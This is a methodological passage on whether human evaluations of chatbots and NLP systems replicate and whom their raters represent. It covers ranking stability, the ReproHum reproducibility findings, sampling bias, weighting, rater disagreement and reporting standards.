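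Scores from two studies will rarely match exactly, and they don't need to if the aim is to choose between systems. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, define success by the order of the systems. A second study confirms the first if every statistically significant difference in the first points the same way in the second, whether or not it is significant there. For n studies with the same design, the stable ranking probability is

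SRP = number of ordered pairs in which the second study confirms the first / [n(n − 1)]

In this invented example, two studies compare three chatbots:

| | A | B | C | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | A above B, A above C |
| Study 2 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | A above B, A above C, C above B |

Study 2 confirms Study 1 because A is again ahead of both B and C. The reverse check fails because C is ahead of B in Study 2 but was behind B in Study 1. One of the two ordered pairs passes, so the stable ranking probability is 0.5.

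The measure is strict when there are many systems, because a single reversal counts as failure. It is also too lenient for small studies. If a study finds no significant differences, there is nothing for a repetition to contradict, so the study always passes. Researchers should therefore also report how many significant differences the studies found.

Riley and colleagues compared study designs using nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by 13 professional raters. They simulated repeated studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings. For English to German, having the same rater score every system's version of a document roughly doubled the stable ranking probability. With a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once was better than rating half as many documents twice.

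The simulated studies drew on the same few raters, so a real repetition with new raters could change the ranking more often. *STABLEVAL* (2026) uses a similar measure, which equals 1 if the ranking stays the same no matter which of the available raters provide the scores. Like the simulations, this measure can't show what people outside that group would prefer.

### Why most evaluations cannot be repeated

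A new team can repeat a study only if it knows what the original team did. The ReproHum project set out to have laboratories in several countries repeat human evaluations from natural language processing, the field that develops software for handling human language. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) report in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* that very few evaluations were suitable for repeating.

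| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Papers from 2018 to 2022 found by a keyword search | 177 |
| Papers with a suitable human evaluation | 116 |
| Papers whose authors replied | 45 |
| Papers with enough information to continue | 20, containing 28 experiments |
| Experiments with all the required details | 20 |
| Experiments chosen for repetition | 6 |
| Chosen experiments without known flaws | 1 |

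Many authors had been graduate students who had since moved on, and nobody had kept the files. Some companies would not release information. Of the 116 papers, 59 did not make clear how many people had taken part.

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, estimate that other teams could repeat about 5% of human evaluations from public information and about 20% with help from the original authors. They checked the 5% figure on a random sample of 20 more papers and found that one had the necessary information. A sample this small gives a very uncertain estimate, but the result is consistent with the larger search.

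The flaws were often basic. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* describes software that loaded the wrong answers for raters to score, researchers who excluded participants without a rule, and published numbers that did not match the data. Repeating a study exactly would reproduce some of these mistakes, but correcting them would change the study. The project therefore decided to standardise experiments and correct them where necessary before repeating them.

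ReproHum excluded evaluations that needed highly specialised raters, such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in rater payments. The 5% and 20% figures therefore do not apply to medical evaluations, which are probably harder to repeat because qualified raters are scarce and expensive.

### How many rankings held?

Laboratories reported their repeat studies through ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks in which the same organisers set work for different teams. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of the 2025 round.

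| What people judged | Systems | Order of systems in the repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 3 | Same |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 3 | Different |
| Informativeness of summaries | 4 | Same |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept their meaning | 6 | Different |
| Overall quality of summaries of long documents | 2 | Same in one repetition, different in another |
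| Whether paraphrases kept their meaning | 4 | Same in both repetitions |

The full order held in five of the eight repetitions. That is better than in the earlier work that *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* reviewed, where no repetition kept the same order on every quality it tested. But some of the eight repetitions compared fewer systems, which made the order easier to reproduce by chance. Raters choosing at random would reproduce the order of two systems half the time, but the order of four only 1 time in 24.

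For the story questions, the new raters scored all three systems 0.57 to 0.94 points lower on a five-point scale but ranked them in the same order, as would be expected if they were simply stricter. The ratings of scientific definitions replicated less well. Two raters in the original study agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions contained errors. For the two new raters, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large difference between the systems almost disappeared.

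Requiring the full order of systems to match can also exaggerate a failure to replicate. In the study of rewritten sentences, four of the six systems had originally scored between 85.3 and 86.8 out of 100, so their order could easily change by chance. A fairer test would count only the significant differences, as the stable ranking probability does. Even so, the system that scored highest in the original study scored lowest in the repetition, falling from 90.3 to 45.8.

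When the original and new raters' results conflicted, Belz and colleagues asked language models to do the same rating task. The models' ratings matched the original raters' more closely on the scientific definitions. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original results were closer to the truth, but note that the new raters may have been unusual. The models could also share a bias with the original raters, so a third group of people would provide better evidence.

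Across the 2023 to 2025 rounds, the organisers compared original and repeated scores on 26 measures. They calculated the spread between the scores as a percentage of their average. By their cut-offs, about eight measures had good reproducibility (up to around 10%), 13 had medium (10% to 30%) and five had poor. The spread was nearly always below 23% in studies with seven or more raters, but those studies also had different tasks and scales, so panel size may not be the reason.

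Only one of the 20 fully documented experiments in the original ReproHum search involved conversations, and none of the six experiments in the 2025 round did. There are plenty of conversational studies to repeat. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) examined 284 papers with human evaluations of long texts, and dialogue was the most common subject, with 40 papers. Belz and colleagues expected the 2025 round to be the last, and no results from a 2026 round seem to have appeared.

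## When does a rater pool speak for people outside it?

Researchers rarely repeat a study with new raters, so readers usually have to judge from the original study how far its result applies to other people.

Researchers who conclude only that three particular doctors preferred chatbot A to chatbot B are treating those doctors as fixed raters, in the sense used in generalisability theory. If they conclude that doctors in general prefer A, they are treating the three as a sample, and they could be wrong simply because three other doctors would have chosen B.

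To support the claim about doctors in general, researchers have to say which doctors they mean, such as general practitioners in England. They also have to choose raters by a method that gives everyone in that population a known chance of selection. The margin of error has to include differences between raters, as in the variance formula for comparing two chatbots.

Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, describe similar requirements for studies in which doctors read scans with and without an AI's help. The researchers, who work for the US Food and Drug Administration, explain that the results should ideally apply to future patients and users, so both the cases and the doctors should be representative, and the analysis should allow for variation in both.

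When researchers have few raters, they sometimes limit their conclusions to those raters. In *Evaluation of deep-learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations*, five doctors rated the quality of scans that software had reconstructed in different ways. The researchers treated the doctors as fixed because there were so few of them. When they also tried treating them as a sample of a larger group of doctors, the confidence intervals widened and at least three differences lost statistical significance. The fixed analysis is legitimate, but its conclusions apply only to those five doctors. It omits the uncertainty about how other doctors would rate the scans, which is greater when the panel is small.

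Using a formula meant for randomly sampled raters doesn't make the raters a random sample. According to *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the intraclass correlation ICC(2,1) suits raters who are a random sample from a larger population, and ICC(3,1) suits raters who are the only ones of interest. Jafari and colleagues reported ICC(2,1) for three psychiatrists, but had picked them for their different specialties and outlooks.

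Unanimity among a few raters can also be weaker evidence than it looks. All four audiologists in the study by Li and colleagues scored the AI above the human audiologists. If the profession were evenly split, four audiologists chosen at random would all favour the AI about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so their agreement alone does not rule out an even split. The size of the AI's lead is further evidence, but only if the four resemble other audiologists.

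### Why 10,000 raters can be wrong

In an invented example, a population consists of two equal groups. An answer from a chatbot would get approval from 70% of group A and 40% of group B, or 55% of the whole population. A researcher recruits online, where group A is easier to reach, and ends up with nine people from A for every one from B. The approval rate she can expect is

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%

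which is 12 points too high.

| Raters | Expected result | 95% margin of error | Distance from the true 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | ±9 points | 12 points |
| 1,000 | 67% | ±3 points | 12 points |
| 10,000 | 67% | ±1 point | 12 points |

With 10,000 raters, she would report that between 66% and 68% of people approve, and would be almost certain of a wrong answer. Elangovan and colleagues warn of the same problem in large rater pools that do not represent the target population.

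A rater pool can be skewed in ways that census categories don't capture, and recruiting more people the same way would repeat the bias. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two Namibian languages, will draw its raters from about 40 volunteers already involved in the project, and it notes that they are likely to be supporters. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people recruited through Prolific stood in for students studying for an exam. Many Prolific workers have experience evaluating AI and an incentive to pay attention, so they may catch errors that a tired student would miss.

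### Quotas and weights

The researcher in the example could set a quota and recruit 50 people from each group. Or she could keep her current 90 people from group A and 10 from group B, and weight each group A answer by 50/90 and each group B answer by 50/10. Both methods give an expected result of 55%, but they aren't equally precise.

| 100 raters | Expected result | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
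| 90 and 10, unweighted | 67% | ±9 points |
| 90 and 10, weighted | 55% | ±16 points |
| 50 and 50 | 55% | ±9 points |

The margin is wide after weighting because half of the result now depends on ten people. The 100 weighted raters are about as informative as 34 raters split evenly between the groups. An estimate for group B alone would be even less certain. If four of the ten approved, the group's true approval rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

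Weighting also assumes that the people from group B who took part are like those who didn't. If group B's online volunteers are unusually young, and 55% of them approve, the weighted result will stay at 62.5% no matter how many of them join.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends first studying which traits affect both people's willingness to rate and how they rate. Researchers can then record those traits and weight the raters to match a census or a good survey. In the paper's experiments, models that predict whether text is offensive did worse when they were trained on ratings from an unrepresentative pool. Weighting made their predicted probabilities more accurate without any new ratings, although the benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare.

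Petrova and colleagues used quotas to collect between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons of chatbots from each of 22 overlapping groups, then weighted the results to US and UK census data. Their model also uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's result towards the overall average, especially where data are scarce. This makes estimates for small groups steadier, but it can make a group with an unusual view look more typical than it is. The weights treat age, ethnicity and politics separately, so they do not correct for a shortage of particular combinations, or for education. All participants came from Prolific, and quotas on such a platform work only if enough people are available. *Pushback in a Haystack* abandoned balanced samples because Prolific had too few Chinese participants.

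Equal quotas are useful for comparing groups, but the combined result won't represent a population in which the groups differ in size. In the DICES chat about "the lynching tree", 61 of the 104 raters (59%) answered "unsafe". Homan and colleagues report that 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters gave this answer, which implies about 64% for the other 56 raters. In a population that is 60% White, 12% Black and 28% other, roughly like the United States, the weighted figure would be 48%, no longer a majority. The margin of error is about 12 points, so the true figure could be above or below half.

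The general population may not be the right one for the raters to represent here. A developer could reasonably give more weight to the people most likely to be hurt by a cheerful remark about lynching. Stating which population the raters are meant to represent at least lets readers see that choice.

### When lower agreement is a good sign

A more representative pool will often agree less. In the example with two groups, two random raters from group A give the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The same calculation for the other pools gives:

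| Pool | Estimated approval (true figure 55%) | How often two random raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 70% | 58.0% |
| 90% A, 10% B | 67% | 55.8% |
| 50% A, 50% B | 55% | 50.5% |

A researcher who chose the pool with the highest agreement would get the worst estimate.

Careless rating lowers agreement too. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and "signal" for disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experience. Many evaluations contain both. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), five researchers rated how demanding various test questions were, then discussed those where their ratings differed by two points or more. Some had misread a term or lacked the necessary knowledge. Cultural background had influenced others,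 and a few could not explain their ratings, perhaps because they had been tired.

The simplest way to tell carelessness from a settled opinion is to ask the same person again, since careless raters contradict themselves more often. Researchers can also include a few items with obvious answers and check whether people with similar backgrounds agree with each other more than with outsiders.

The pattern of labels alone is weaker evidence of why raters disagree. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its instructions after a pilot with about 50 samples, then had five people label each item. All five chose different labels only about 1% of the time, which the paper treats as a sign that unclear instructions were not the main cause of disagreement. But ambiguous wording tends to split raters into two groups, as the boundaries rubric seems to have done with the psychiatrists.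 Even five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ only 3.8% of the time.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a statistical model to separate careless ratings from group opinions. It assumes that each group has one correct label for each item, and that raters either give their group's label or ignore it. The model can therefore keep a minority group's label even if most other raters disagree. In simulations, its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct label for everyone.

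The labels of small groups were again harder to recover. With five ratings per item, the model recovered 92% of the labels of a group that made up 30% of the pool. For a group that made up 10%, the same accuracy would have taken more than 15 ratings per item, probably because many items had no rater from that group. With five random raters, 59% of items would have none from the smaller group (0.9⁵), compared with 17% for the larger one (0.7⁵). Recruiting more people from the small group would be cheaper than collecting more ratings from everyone.

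On real ratings, the method helped other models predict how different groups judge politeness, but not offensiveness. Its assumption that each group has only one correct label per item is also too strong. If most Black raters found a chat unsafe, the model would treat a Black rater who sincerely found it harmless as careless on that item.

### Choosing one behaviour when people still disagree

Some disagreement will remain after researchers have fixed the rubric and removed careless ratings, but a developer may still have to choose one behaviour. Suppose a mental health chatbot can either remind every user that it is not a professional or leave the reminder out. Of 100 clinicians, 60 find the reminder slightly annoying and 40 think it is essential. They give these scores:

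| | Score from the 60 | Score from the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| With the reminder | 3 | 4 | 3.4 |

The average favours the reminder, but a majority vote would remove it.

The best argument for averaging is that it accounts for how strongly people feel, so 40 people who care a lot can outweigh 60 who care a little. But it treats a point on the scale as meaning the same to everyone, so raters who use the whole scale have more influence. Jafari and colleagues object that an average of conflicting standards matches no expert's judgement. They also call averaging a policy choice, which it is, but so is every alternative. In this example, the developer uses the averages only to choose between two behaviours that many clinicians support, so the result isn't a compromise that nobody wanted.

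Majority voting is easy to explain and doesn't depend on how people use the scale, but it disadvantages the 40 clinicians and the users they are worried about. If the same people lose every vote, the chatbot will never reflect their views.

Unlike a formula, deliberation may reveal that one expert misread an answer or knows something the others don't. It may also lead to a better option, such as giving the reminder only when a user asks for a diagnosis. The risk is that people give in without changing their minds. In *DeliChess* (2026), a study of group discussions about chess puzzles, trainee raters matched a reference set of labels 65.4% of the time before they saw it and 92.3% afterwards. *DeliChess* warns against treating the higher figure as independent agreement.

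Jafari and colleagues doubt that deliberation would have helped the psychiatrists, because one of them would have had to abandon a clinical philosophy. But the study did not test this, because the psychiatrists discussed only practice examples. A fair test would have them discuss the answers they disagreed on most and then score new ones separately. Researchers who use deliberation should keep the original scores. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, kept them when reviewers settled the cases that the raters had left unresolved.

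Publishing the full distribution of ratings preserves the most information about disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes 31,250 human ratings and comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, which may have several equally good answers. A developer who saw a 60–40 split over the reminder would know that clinicians disagree and might let each clinic decide, but she couldn't tell from the split which default to choose. Jafari and colleagues suggest more cautious behaviour or human review where experts disagree most. A distribution also describes only the people in the pool, and all the raters for *Artificial Hivemind* had English as their first language.

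Reporting results separately for each group shows which groups a decision would disadvantage. A developer might then reject any answer that one group considers unsafe, but with small groups this rule would often reject answers by chance. Suppose 20% of people in each of 12 groups consider an answer unsafe, and the study has ten raters per group. In about a third of such studies, at least half the raters in one or more groups will call the answer unsafe, even though the groups don't differ.

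Jafari and colleagues suggest grouping experts by clinical approach, which the experts would declare before scoring. This might explain more of the differences in their scores than age or ethnicity does, but researchers should check that experts with the same approach agree more with each other, since one group with similar moral values in the 21-country study did not.

Whichever method a developer prefers, she should commit to it before seeing the scores. With the reminder, the method alone decides the outcome.

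### Would more psychiatrists have helped?

Jafari and colleagues write that the psychiatrists differed in ways that "neither aggregation nor larger annotator pools can resolve". Adding raters would not make psychiatrists agree about reminders. It would make the average score more stable, but that average would depend on how many raters held each view.

But three people are too few to show how common each view is. One of the three psychiatrists insisted on an explicit reminder. Even if the three had been a random sample, the share of all psychiatrists who would insist on one could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. If 33 of 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists had insisted on one, the range would be 24% to 43%.

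The share of psychiatrists who require a reminder would matter to a developer, because 2% would make it an unusual opinion, while half would mean the profession is divided. A larger pool could also reveal standards that none of the three psychiatrists holds. If one psychiatrist in five holds a particular standard, a random panel of three will miss it 51% of the time, and a panel of 20 about 1% of the time.

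Jafari and colleagues are more careful later in the paper, where they describe the result as an existence proof, note that all three psychiatrists trained in the United States, and call for replication with other panels. Counting the opinions of more panels would not show which standard is right.

### What to report about raters

Few papers give readers enough information to judge whom the raters represent. Elangovan and colleagues cite reviews in which fewer than 3% of papers described their raters' demographics and 18% of papers with human evaluations reported agreement between raters. Both reviews predate ChatGPT, so practice may have improved.

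Researchers should name the population they want to describe and explain how they recruited raters, including how many people refused. They should disclose pay and any connection with the developer. If they weighted the results or removed raters, they should also report the results without those changes.

Results for each rater are useful too, especially with a small panel, because an average can hide how far the raters agree on which models are better. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when to ask before acting, has three raters. The models' scores varied widely depending on whose labels were used, but the same three models came top under each rater. In the emoji study by Sadab and Sakhawat, by contrast, only five of the 28 comparisons between models went the same way for all three raters.

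If scoring continues for months, readers also need to know who scored what and when. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent whose reviewers changed over time. Differences between fortnightly batches explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. One reviewer scored response speed 1.40 standard deviations lower than a colleague, but conversation structure only 0.13 lower. If that reviewer had taken over halfway through, the agent would have seemed to become much slower. The paper recommends overlapping reviewers' work so that researchers can tell a change in the agent from a change of reviewer.

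Researchers can report much of this in a few sentences. In a hypothetical study, they might write that they invited 60 general practitioners chosen at random from a register in England, that 22 took part for £200 each, and that none had worked with either developer. They could add that 17 of the 22 preferred chatbot A (77%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 92%), and that they removed nobody. Readers would then know which doctors the result is about, and that the 38 who did not take part might have chosen differently.
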